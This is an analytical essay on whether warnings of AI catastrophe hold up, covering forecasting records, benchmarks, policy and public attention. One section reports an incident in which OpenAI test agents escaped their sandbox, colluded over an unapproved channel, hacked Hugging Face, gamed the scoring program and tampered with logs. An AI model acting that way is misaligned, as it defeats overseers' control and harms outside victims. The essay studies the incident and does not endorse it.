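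The companies' response to the NSA fits their public warnings less well. VandeHei says the administration asked them to pause their codebreaking research, and that it is unclear whether they all did. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China would steal the results. OpenAI and Anthropic appear to be carrying on, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), which quotes their statement: "Slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries." Five days earlier, Amodei had asked for a law letting the government block the training of dangerous models.

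A good defence of this is that cryptographers have always tested codes by trying to break them, and that defenders benefit if they find a weakness before an enemy does. But the sentence also makes the same argument as Altman's 2015 email. Anyone can use that argument against any pause, including the ones Altman and Amodei now want.

Evan Greer of Fight for the Future distrusts the companies about as much as anyone does, but she still thinks that unregulated AI threatens human rights "if not humanity itself". The two views are consistent. She fears that people will use AI to kill each other and that swarms of agents will do immense harm. She wants strict regulation that covers the harm companies have already done as well as future harm, and says that Congress should act without doing "whatever the AI bros tell them to", according to Truthout. She wants legislators to listen to independent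 experts and to the people AI affects most. On encryption, those experts would first need to see what the companies found.

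## Whether AI's present successes undercut the denial

Independent experts have a record that anyone can check, and on AI it is mixed. Some of the best-known sceptics said that language models would not manage things they now do every day. People who take the warnings seriously often build an argument on those mistakes:

1. Sceptics said that AI could not do certain things, or not for a very long time.
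2. AI now does them.
3. So sceptics are worse judges of AI than they seemed.
4. So their assurance that AI won't destroy or overpower us deserves less trust.

Alexander makes a version of this argument against Pinker, who he says has doubted at each generation of GPT that the next would be much cleverer. The weak point is the move from the third line to the fourth, because someone can be bad at predicting what a machine will be able to do and still be good at predicting what it will do to us. Also, if a sceptic talked you down from a 10% chance of catastrophe to 2%, learning that the sceptic is unreliable gives you reason to go back to 10%, but not higher.

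AI's successes also weaken the denial, and more seriously, by making the first of the four steps, the arrival of superintelligence, more likely. Someone who gives that step a 20% chance and each of the other three 50% ends up with a 2.5% chance of all four happening. If AI's progress persuades them to raise the 20% to 80%, the total rises to 10%, even though they have learned nothing new about the later steps. So a sceptic who was calm mainly because they thought AI would never be that capable has a lot to reconsider.

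Other sceptics have much less. Prakash Narayanan, who co-hosts a podcast about AI, expects AI to start improving itself within a year and thinks it may already be smarter than any individual human. He still puts the chance of doom by 2050 at "literally zero", according to Shapira, in *There’s ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*. His reason is that somebody has to pay for every data centre, so the market will keep any one AI from running away with the future. No test score could shake that view. (The events of July 2026 might, since OpenAI was paying for the computers on which its agents planned an attack it knew nothing about.)

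The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter took the opposite view on both questions. In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, Aaronson recalls that in 2022 Hofstadter, Pinker and Marcus were all more impressed by GPT-3's blunders than by its abilities. But Hofstadter was also terrified of how powerful its successors might become.

### What Pinker, Marcus and LeCun expected

Pinker told Alexander that bets should be about verifiable predictions, not winning over an audience. That is a good standard, but his own doubts about AI are hard to judge by it. Alexander traces them to 2019, the year of GPT-2, and nobody can judge a general doubt right or wrong if it has no deadline. His 2022 doubt, about the arithmetic problem with the trophies, was specific enough to test, and GPT-4 proved it wrong within a year.

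Whether Pinker was also wrong in 2023 to doubt exponential improvement depends on the measure. A test score can't grow exponentially for long, because it stops at 100%. The length of the tasks that models can finish has no such limit and has been doubling every few months. One reader of the interview *Steven Pinker on ChatGPT and AGI (Feb 2023)* was already complaining that Pinker's idea of what AI can do was going out of date.

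Gary Marcus, to his credit, has made more checkable predictions than almost any other sceptic. His essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" appeared in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT, and has held up badly. That spring he also offered Elon Musk a bet on five things AI would not be able to do in 2029. One was to work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen, and that prediction looks safe enough for now. Another was to convert arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check. OpenAI says one of its models did this for a very hard proof in September 2026. The proof came from the company's own agents, so it wasn't an arbitrary one, but this part of Marcus's bet looks less safe than it did.

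He did much better in 2024, when he forecast that several companies would match GPT-4, that none would leap far ahead that year, that prices would fall, and that models would keep making things up. *2025 in AI predictions* records his prediction that no single system would manage more than four of the ten tasks in 2025. The tasks came from a bet he had made with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. This was a cautious forecast, because they include writing books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize.

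Yann LeCun's prediction about models trained only on text is a clear example of a supposed limit that AI has passed. In January 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that an object on a table obviously moves when you push the table, but that no text explains this. He concluded that a model trained only on text would never learn it, not even a "GPT-5000". About a year later, chatbots were correctly answering questions about what happens to the object.

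In 2023 LeCun argued mathematically that a language model's answers are less likely to be right the longer they get. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course for good, an answer of *n* tokens is right with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand, a 1,000-token answer would be right 37% of the time and a 10,000-token answer almost never. The algebra is correct, but the formula assumes that a model can't go back and correct a mistake. Newer models often do, and their developers also connect them to programs that check their work. LeCun had said the problem couldn't be fixed without a major redesign, so he could reply that these changes amount to one.

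All three men saw models making a mistake and concluded that the models would keep making it. That is a good reason to be wary of similar claims, including LeCun's view, reported by the French magazine Alliancy in September 2026, that language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence. But it gives us little reason to dismiss Marcus's claim about how hard it would be to kill everyone, because he bases that claim on how wars work and not on GPT-4's arithmetic.

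### Forecasts from the alarmed side

I. J. Good, who described the intelligence explosion in 1965, thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them at reading scans within five years, or perhaps ten, but hospitals still employ many of them.

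More recent forecasts have failed too. Musk said in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, which *2025 in AI predictions* marks as mostly false. The same list has Aidan McLau giving a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025, meaning one of seven famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar reward. None did, but OpenAI announced a solution to one of them in September 2026. A forecast that is eight months early is still wrong, but anyone who planned around it would have been better prepared than someone who assumed it would never happen.

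Experts as a group have both underestimated and overestimated AI's progress. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* revisits, with some admiration, a 2016 survey in which Katja Grace asked 352 AI researchers when machines would reach various milestones. They expected AI to write good high-school essays by about 2026, but teachers were already panicking about ChatGPT in 2022. By 2025 forecasters had started to overestimate progress. According to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), one group expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, to reach 88% by the end of that year, but it reached 81%. The same group underestimated the leading AI companies' revenue, guessing only about half of what they would earn. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* adds that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to make more aggressive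 forecasts about test scores.

Daniel Kokotajlo has the best record on this side. In 2021 he published a year-by-year forecast of AI up to 2026. Alexander, in *Introducing AI 2027*, jokes that Kokotajlo got it all right, then admits to some misses. Kokotajlo expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025 and America to restrict chip exports to China in 2024, but both happened in 2022. He also expected a rise in AI-written propaganda, which didn't happen. Alexander is a friendly judge, since he later worked with Kokotajlo on "AI 2027". Still, by his account AI's abilities arrived on time or early, while the predicted harm didn't occur. The harm OpenAI had feared from GPT-2 didn't occur either.

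The forecasters behind "AI 2027" have graded their own work, at least for 2025. They estimate that progress on the things they could measure ran at about 65% of the speed in their scenario, so that a year of the story took about eighteen months. Some results in detail:

| Prediction for 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified rises from 72% to 85% by the middle of the year | 74.5%, about a fifth of the expected gain |
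| The leading company's yearly revenue reaches $18 billion | About $20 billion, at OpenAI |
| Its value reaches $500 billion in June | OpenAI got there by October |
| AI agents impress in demonstrations but are unreliable in practice | Broadly right, in the forecasters' view |

The 65% figure depends on some debatable choices. Seven of the fifteen measurable predictions concern computing power, and a plain average over all fifteen gives 75%. The forecasters had also published a graph of task lengths that contained an error. Progress was at 66% of the predicted pace when measured against the erroneous line, but slightly ahead when measured against a corrected one. The forecasters give both figures and link to the spreadsheet.

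They wrote that if the 65% pace continued, the jump from fully automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they moved that to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Pinker's joke that their most likely year was six weeks away therefore relies on a date they had already abandoned.

It would also be unfair to expect every detail to come true. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail, and knew that any one detail might be unlikely. Ten independent details that are each 80% likely have only an 11% chance of all being right. But this also means that a good grade for 2025 doesn't show that the ending will come true. One commenter on a copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*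 wrote that nobody can grade the claim that a model is aligned "until something goes properly wrong".

Some sceptics have also committed themselves to a date. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) confidently forecast that by Christmas 2027 nothing particularly scary would have happened and AI would still not be improving itself in any meaningful way. With a year to go, the prediction that nothing scary would happen already looks doubtful.

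### How quickly the scores rose

Comparisons of AI models can easily mislead, because companies choose favourable tests and give their models different amounts of help. Three outside tests come reasonably close to a fair comparison.

FrontierMath, run by the research group Epoch AI, is a collection of unpublished problems written by mathematicians. Tier 4 is its hardest part. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts the player into small game-like worlds without instructions, and people can solve all of them. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, estimates a task horizon for each model. This is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time, measured by how long skilled people need to do it.

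| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5%, the best score in July 2025 | 97.6%, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5%, Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | 62.7%, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
| METR's task horizon | 3.5 minutes, GPT-4, released March 2023 | At least 16 hours, Claude Mythos Preview, tested March 2026 |

The first comparison isn't perfect, because Epoch AI corrected many faulty problems in June 2026 and cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. But corrections can explain at most a small part of a rise from 5% to nearly 98%. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra got the 99.9% reported in headlines with memory tools that OpenAI had designed. ARC Prize uses the 62.7% figure to compare it with other models.

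A 16-hour horizon on METR's test means that a model fails half of the tasks that would take a person that long, so it doesn't show that the model can replace someone for two working days. A project made of four such tasks in sequence would succeed about 6% of the time. The tasks are also mostly technical, with clear goals. METR said in May that readings above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had, so the test could no longer show how much better one top model was than another, and it could miss either a slowdown or a sharp speedup in progress.

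Those scores are also a little old, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all released newer models by 19 November. Zvi wrote that day in *AI #195*, a weekly newsletter, that superintelligent AI researchers might or might not arrive within a year.

### Profits, an enzyme and a proof

In *The Rage of the AI Guy*, the critic Freddie deBoer asks only that people excited about AI look at the world around them. McKinsey did something similar in *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey published in August. It found that 40% of companies with more than a billion dollars in revenue were rolling out AI agents widely, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies that saw any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

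This is a problem for anyone who expects test scores to turn quickly into economic power, and it is what Narayanan and Kapoor's theory of slow adoption predicts. It doesn't show that AI has stopped improving. The survey figure counts companies that report an effect, not the size of the effect, so it would stay at 37% even if those companies were gaining twice as much as before. It is also weak evidence about danger, because AI can do harm without raising anyone's profits, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked another company.

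Some of the scientific claims are disputed. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system. A group in Copenhagen then said it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* If the group is right, Claude assisted human researchers rather than making the discovery alone.

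The most famous claim is OpenAI's, made on 8 September in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had wondered for about ninety years whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. An unreleased OpenAI system produced a proof that it can. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, about 10,000 agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, and a model then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

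Quanta Magazine ran the headline *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). IBTimes Australia was more careful, noting that no outsider had verified the proof and that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, had not accepted it. The lack of acceptance means very little, since the institute couldn't yet have accepted any proof from September 2026. Its rules require publication and then a wait of at least two years.

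If Lean accepts the proof, the steps are almost certainly valid, and mathematicians mainly have to check that the statement being proved is the Navier–Stokes problem and not a subtly easier one. That is far less work than refereeing an ordinary proof of this difficulty. The quarrel over credit doesn't affect this check. OpenAI had started work after hearing that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had settled a related problem, and it later recognised that they had solved that problem first.

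In late November, Zvi wrote in *AI #196* that Alpöge and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven problems, and that Anthropic had since used Claude to cut the Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. At ten seconds a line and eight hours a day, a person would need more than sixteen years to read the long version and about a month to read the short one. One newsletter is weak evidence for such a large claim, which deserves more caution than the Navier–Stokes result until mathematicians have examined the statement being proved.

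Even with these doubts, "AI can't reason" has become hard to defend as a claim about what AI can produce. A sceptic can still say that AI isn't really reasoning, but that is a view about what "reasoning" means.

### What OpenAI's agents did in July

Test scores measure ability, and the Hugging Face incident is the best evidence so far of how capable agents behave when nobody is watching closely. Hugging Face runs a website for sharing AI models and data. In July OpenAI was running several models through ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, inside sandboxes, which are closed environments meant to isolate software from other systems. The models communicated through unauthorised channels, got onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems. OpenAI says that an unreleased research model, comparable in scale to its GPT-5.6 Sol, was behind most of this, and that the models were running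 with reduced safeguards.

OpenAI invited METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, to investigate. Three people spent a total of six days at the company (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board that OpenAI had not approved. About 700 of them joined the attack. In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) writes that within four hours the agents had a way to cheat on the whole test. They then spent days getting the scoring program to accept the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs along the way.

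According to early accounts, such as Fortune's (2026), the agents were searching Hugging Face for the test's answers. The investigators thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. Either way, they were trying to get a better score. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune that the agent "wasn’t trying to break things" and had been fairly cautious while it mapped what it could do.

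According to an extract that readers discuss under the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, at least one agent refused to take part. It inferred that another agent was behind the suspicious uploads it had found and called this malicious. This is mildly encouraging because it suggests that training can produce agents that object, but the refusal did not stop the other agents.

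The people in charge did worse. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour first emerged in OpenAI's research systems in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that over the following weeks the company missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, and failed to act on others. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th. OpenAI worked out on the 20th that its own agents had probably carried it out.

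### Bad security, bad training or a loss of control

A columnist for the Irish site TechCentral.ie argues that AI has no mind and can't decide anything, so the agents were only copying the hackers in their training data. To the columnist, the real scandal is that nobody had cut the test off from the outside world. The point about security is right, and it applies to many companies besides OpenAI. But weak security explains only how the agents got out, not why they tried.

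An essay in Breakthrough Journal does explain why the models tried. Its two writers, who have spent their careers arguing against environmental doom, say that training rewarded cheating whenever it went undetected, which taught the models to cheat and to hide it. OpenAI then gave these models impossible tasks, an almost unlimited computing budget and a leaky sandbox. The writers conclude that there is little sign of agents acting of their own volition.

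This explanation of the causes is convincing, but it doesn't count against the warnings, because it describes the second of the four steps, in which a system picks up aims its makers didn't intend. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI similarly called the breach a failure of alignment as much as of security.

The essay also calls misalignment an incoherent idea, partly because people disagree about what they want from AI. They do disagree about autonomous weapons. In July, however, OpenAI and Hugging Face both wanted the agents to stay in the sandbox, and the agents broke their instructions.

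Its writers are more convincing when they say that the well-known incidents all happened in training or testing. They compare these tests to the test flights of a new aircraft, in which pilots deliberately look for the point of failure, and say there is no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in products on sale with reasonable safeguards. That offers customers some reassurance, but Hugging Face was not a customer, and a test that harms outsiders has itself gone wrong. Developers also use their newest models internally long before anyone can buy them, so a dangerous model would appear first in research systems.

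One of the three investigators, writing in a personal capacity, reached a much darker view. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* calls the incident a "major warning shot" and suggests in its subtitle that there may not be another. Two of the findings support the alarm, because they describe behavior that ordinary software faults don't produce. Hundreds of agents that were supposed to work alone cooperated for days, and they tried to alter the records that people would use to check on them.

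Whether this was a loss of control depends on whether the term covers failing to stop a system or only being unable to stop it. For several days nobody at OpenAI stopped the agents, because nobody there understood what they were doing. Once the company knew, it could contain them. The agents' aim was also narrow and trivial. They broke into a company to improve their test scores, and that aim gives a system no obvious reason to get rid of the people who test it.

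We lack several facts that would help to choose between these readings. OpenAI confined the investigation to 7–13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so it could not cover May, when the behaviour took shape. Some readers on LessWrong objected that OpenAI had imposed very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent inquiry. METR has asked for deeper investigations that could trace the misbehaviour in such incidents to particular training runs and test whether the developer's remedy works. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* says these could take weeks or months.

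### From ability to catastrophe

The evidence for the warning's four steps, restated here as events that people could observe, thins out from the first to the last.

| Step | Evidence for it | What is missing | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater ability | Steep rises on three outside tests; a machine-checked proof | Superiority at nearly all mental tasks | Direct, for rapid progress |
| Unsanctioned action | About 700 agents joined an attack nobody had asked for | Cases in products on sale with normal safeguards | Direct |
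| Failure of oversight at scale | OpenAI missed signs for weeks and learned of the attack late | Agents that people found but could not stop | Partial |
| Irreversible harm | Scenarios and arguments | Any example | None |

The first row is direct evidence of progress but only indirect evidence of superintelligence. An AI could surpass the best mathematicians and still fall short of the best people at running a company or winning a war, and the McKinsey figures show how much ordinary work is hard to automate.

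The second row has changed most since the arguments of 2023. Until recently, people who said an AI might pursue a goal in ways its makers had forbidden relied on thought experiments like the coffee robot, or on small laboratory demonstrations. Now a real case, with a victim, confirms that capable agents will sometimes break rules and hide evidence to reach an ordinary goal. It doesn't confirm Bostrom's larger claim that, whatever their goal, they will resist being switched off or try to gain power.

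The number of agents matters more for oversight than how clever each one was. A person can read one agent's messages, but nobody reads 70,000 as they arrive. OpenAI could use other AI systems to read them, but it would then have to trust those systems. Still, better monitoring would probably have caught the failure in July. The partial support in the table would become direct only if agents kept operating after a developer had noticed them and tried to shut them down.

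Nothing comparable exists for irreversible harm. The RAND researchers who looked for routes to extinction worked from scenarios, and an essay in Breakthrough Journal finds some of their conclusions odd. RAND discounted nuclear war because the world has too few usable warheads to kill everyone, but thought an AI might secretly make enough powerful greenhouse gas to do it. The essay asks why an AI that could take over so much industry couldn't build more warheads. It adds that hundreds of millions of deaths would be reason enough to worry.

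Waiting for an example of this step would be too dangerous, but investigators can study how far a misbehaving agent would go. METR wants them to establish after an incident, among other things, whether the agent would have been willing to do something worse in other circumstances. Nobody has published an answer for the July agents.

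## What alarm and dismissal do to public attention and policy

Philip Ball, a British science writer, believes that Coxon and Hubinger meant what they said in September, but he thinks the uproar over their posts was bad for public debate. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) writes that the AI dangers that need urgent laws include fraud, child abuse images, violated copyright and deepfakes that subvert democracy. People who take extinction seriously complain instead that calling the danger a fantasy keeps governments from preparing for it. Researchers can measure the effects that both sides complain about, but so far they have measured few of them.

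### The distraction argument

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna make the distraction argument in *The AI Con* (2025). They think people who promise that AI will save the world and people who fear it will end the world are spreading the same hype, because both assume that an enormously powerful machine is coming. Meanwhile, ordinary software is already doing damage that safeguards against superintelligence would not prevent. In 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home for a theft he hadn't committed, because a face-recognition program had matched his licence photo to a blurry image from a shop's camera.

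The argument is strongest when it rests only on the premise that institutions have limited time and money, without accusing anyone of lying or claiming that the public has stopped caring about people like Williams. A committee can hold only so many hearings before an election, and a foundation can spend each dollar only once. Jack Stilgoe says that legislators who write rules for a machine that doesn't exist yet give up on "the hard work of governing the technology in front of us". Airtime is limited too, and the Prospect essay criticises reporters for ignoring the industry's critics or putting them in a "sceptics box".

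Ball also thinks reports of agents "gone rogue" misplace the blame for the Hugging Face attack. He cites Melanie Mitchell's reply that OpenAI's staff could have shut the model down at any time if they had been paying attention. A legislator who remembers the attack as a machine rebelling may consider how to restrain machines but not who at OpenAI was supposed to be monitoring the model.

According to Swoboda and colleagues, Timnit Gebru accuses investors in AI companies of bad faith, blaming them for the diversion of attention. Stilgoe makes the milder claim that the extinction story may create a smokescreen for the real dangers, whether or not anyone intends it to.

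Swoboda and colleagues reduce the argument to two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment.
- It lets technology executives dominate debates about policy while they ask to regulate themselves.
- It lets companies steer public discussion towards the future.
- It leads politicians to concentrate on laws about future AI.

The second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today.

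They doubt both premises. Investment in generative AI nearly octupled in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the fear. Executives dominate policy debates in many industries, usually by playing dangers down. The second premise assumes that attention to one danger comes at the expense of another, but a frightening subject can draw new attention to the whole field. They cite a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, which found that public interest in AI ethics, judging by Google searches, had held steady or grown, and that organisations working on it were still getting money.

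Steady interest in present harms doesn't fully answer the argument that fear of AI distracts from them. Suppose a newspaper runs 100 stories about AI one year, 60 of them about present harms, and 300 the next, 90 of them about present harms. Coverage of present harms has risen by half, but its share has fallen from 60% to 30%. Whether readers are distracted depends on whether they respond to the amount or the share. Swoboda and colleagues also concede some trade-offs. For instance, cleaning biased and toxic material out of training data might help with present harms but do very little to prevent a takeover.

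*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper by a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, responds to a *Nature* editorial that called stories about existential risk "fearmongering". It asks why we shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. Most readers can easily care about both, but a committee with only one free week before its recess has to choose between them.

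### Three experiments with headlines

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), by two political scientists at the University of Zurich, is the best direct test of the distraction argument. It reports three online experiments from the first half of 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Nobody could take part twice. The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, and balanced the samples by gender and ideology.

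The study had four groups. One read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a catastrophic threat. Another read about its immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and the fourth read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the texts would differ in subject but not in tone.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Depending on the experiment, they judged how capable AI was of causing an outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. If the distraction argument applies to individual readers, those who had just read about catastrophe should have rated immediate harms lower than those who had read nothing.

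| Effect of the catastrophe headlines on ratings of | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | Not reported | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | Not reported | +0.12, uncertain |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | Not measured | +0.36, uncertain | +0.07, no clear effect |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | Not measured | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, no clear effect |

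Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 predictions in advance. At the usual 5% threshold, three or four of 69 effects would look real by chance alone, so they also calculated stricter figures that adjust for the number of tests. The only sign of distraction, the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, just missed the threshold after this adjustment. The third, larger experiment did not reproduce it. In the first experiment, reading about catastrophe made people slightly more worried about immediate harms.

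In the third experiment, which compared all three measures, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones and that immediate harms were more likely, but they expected both kinds to have a similar impact. That is odd, since existential harms include the end of humanity, and it suggests that a ten-point scale is too narrow to show how much worse extinction would be.

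The paper's title is a little stronger than its results. The experiments found no consistent evidence of distraction, which is good evidence against a large effect on readers but doesn't rule out a small one. Participants also read only five headlines, while in September 2026 people saw such headlines for weeks. And participants could rate every danger as serious, but a legislator with time for only one bill has to choose which danger to prioritize.

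*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, similarly concludes that the experiments count against a simple version of the distraction argument but don't establish what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and expertise. It discusses them alongside work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can leave a "visibility gap" around already documented harms. The obvious next step would be to study legislators, editors and funders directly.

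The polls of autumn 2026 are a rough check on the experiments. In an October poll by ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos, 73% of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, and 65% saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs. Only 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Worry about some present harms had also been growing. About two-thirds of Democrats were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from about half in 2025, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. Nobody knows what these figures would have been without the warnings, but most Americans still saw a high risk to jobs after weeks of talk about extinction.

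### What legislators passed

If talk of extinction crowds out attention to present harms, we should expect governments that act on frontier AI to do less about the damage AI already causes. Swoboda and colleagues could test this only up to 2024, when California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047. Laws on frontier models have since passed or taken effect in several places, which allows a better test.

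| Where | Frontier AI | Harms AI already does |
|---|---|---|
| California | SB 53, signed in September 2025 | SB 243, on chatbots that act as companions, signed in October 2025; SB 7, on bosses who let software discipline or fire workers, vetoed that month |
| New York | RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 | A law requiring advertisers to disclose AI-generated performers, signed the same month |
| US Congress | No comparable law | Take It Down Act (2025), against publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones |
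| European Union | Duties for makers of the largest general-purpose models, which began to apply in August 2025 | Duties for high-risk uses, postponed from August 2026 to December 2027 and August 2028 |

California and New York each passed both kinds of law within a few months. Newsom said he vetoed SB 7 because it was too broad and would burden businesses using harmless tools. Governors often raise that objection to bills that employers dislike, so the veto is weak evidence for the distraction argument, even though it came just after he signed the frontier law.

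In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. The ban would have blocked rules on both deepfakes and frontier models, and it was opposed by campaigners for child safety and for musicians as well as by people worried about superintelligence.

The European Union is the best example for the distraction argument, although there were other reasons for what it did. Its high-risk duties cover AI that helps to decide who gets a job, a loan or a place at a school, which are the uses that Bender and Hanna worry about. The EU postponed those duties but kept its rules for the largest models, which deal partly with loss of control. However, the technical standards were late, companies had complained about the cost, and European politicians feared falling behind America and China. The high-risk duties would also affect thousands of companies, while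 the rules for the largest models affect only a few, so far more companies had a reason to lobby against the high-risk duties. Colorado also postponed its law against algorithmic discrimination in 2025, and it had no law on frontier models that could have drawn attention away from it.

So talk of extinction doesn't seem to stop governments from acting on present harms, but it could easily take up some of the time and money they would otherwise spend on them. A list of laws can't show whether it does, because it leaves out how many inspectors a government hired and which bills never got a hearing.

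### Whether alarm backfires

In *Enlightenment Now*, Steven Pinker argues that warnings of doom can do harm. People who hear too many of them may stop listening or give up on the future, and frightened governments may start an arms race. According to IT之家, he added in his letter to Alexander that dwelling on doomsday doesn't help against the dangers he does take seriously.

Research on weather warnings offers some support for the worry about false alarms. A 2009 study by Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that American tornadoes killed more people in areas where false warnings had been more common. A typical increase in that rate (one standard deviation) went with 12–29% more deaths. But Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied people on the Carolina coast after two hurricanes in 1996 and found little sign that an unnecessary evacuation order made them ignore the next one.

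Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn tested the idea in a 2015 laboratory experiment. Participants decided whether to salt a town's roads on nights when a computer warned of frost. Making false alarms slightly rarer did not noticeably change how often people followed the advice. Telling them the probability of frost did, and also improved their decisions. On that evidence, Hubinger was right to give a number instead of only saying that AI might kill everyone. But a forecaster can check whether frost follows on about a tenth of the nights with a 10% forecast. Ball says Hubinger's figure seems "plucked out of thin air", and Hubinger can't point to any such record.

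People can also act on a false alarm, which may do more damage than ignoring it. In 1976 a strain of swine flu killed a young soldier in New Jersey, and health officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic. The US government vaccinated more than 40 million people, but no pandemic came, and the vaccine gave a few hundred of them Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can paralyse. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the affair for the government, criticised officials for deciding to make the vaccine and to use it at the same time. With AI, a government could first build the means to halt a training run and decide later whether to use them.

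The best evidence for fatalism is a survey of 3,008 registered American voters from around the start of June 2026. *NEW POLL* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. Of all respondents, 25% thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two. Some of them may have given up hope. Others may have been thinking of a distant century, or may have said "likely" without much thought because nothing depended on their answer.

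In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the results of 127 papers on frightening messages and found that such messages generally changed attitudes and behaviour in the intended direction. The messages worked better when they included advice on what to do, and the study found no circumstances in which they backfired. This research doesn't suggest that fear usually paralyses people. But most of the messages were about things like smoking, and ordinary voters can do much less about a data centre than smokers can do about their smoking.

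By late September most Americans wanted action on AI. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, 55% called a slowdown a good thing and 13% a bad thing, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. This support suggests that most people had not given up, since those who had would have little reason to care about safety standards.

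The argument that alarm speeds up the AI race has better support, at least where people who can build AI are concerned. Altman used the danger as a reason to start OpenAI, and Coxon says his colleagues at Anthropic reason similarly. Gary Marcus complained in 2025 that "AI 2027" worked almost as marketing for companies that want investors to believe human-level AI is close. If he is right, the scenario helped raise money for the race it warned about. The *Nature* editorial warned that talk of doomsday would also drive nations to compete.

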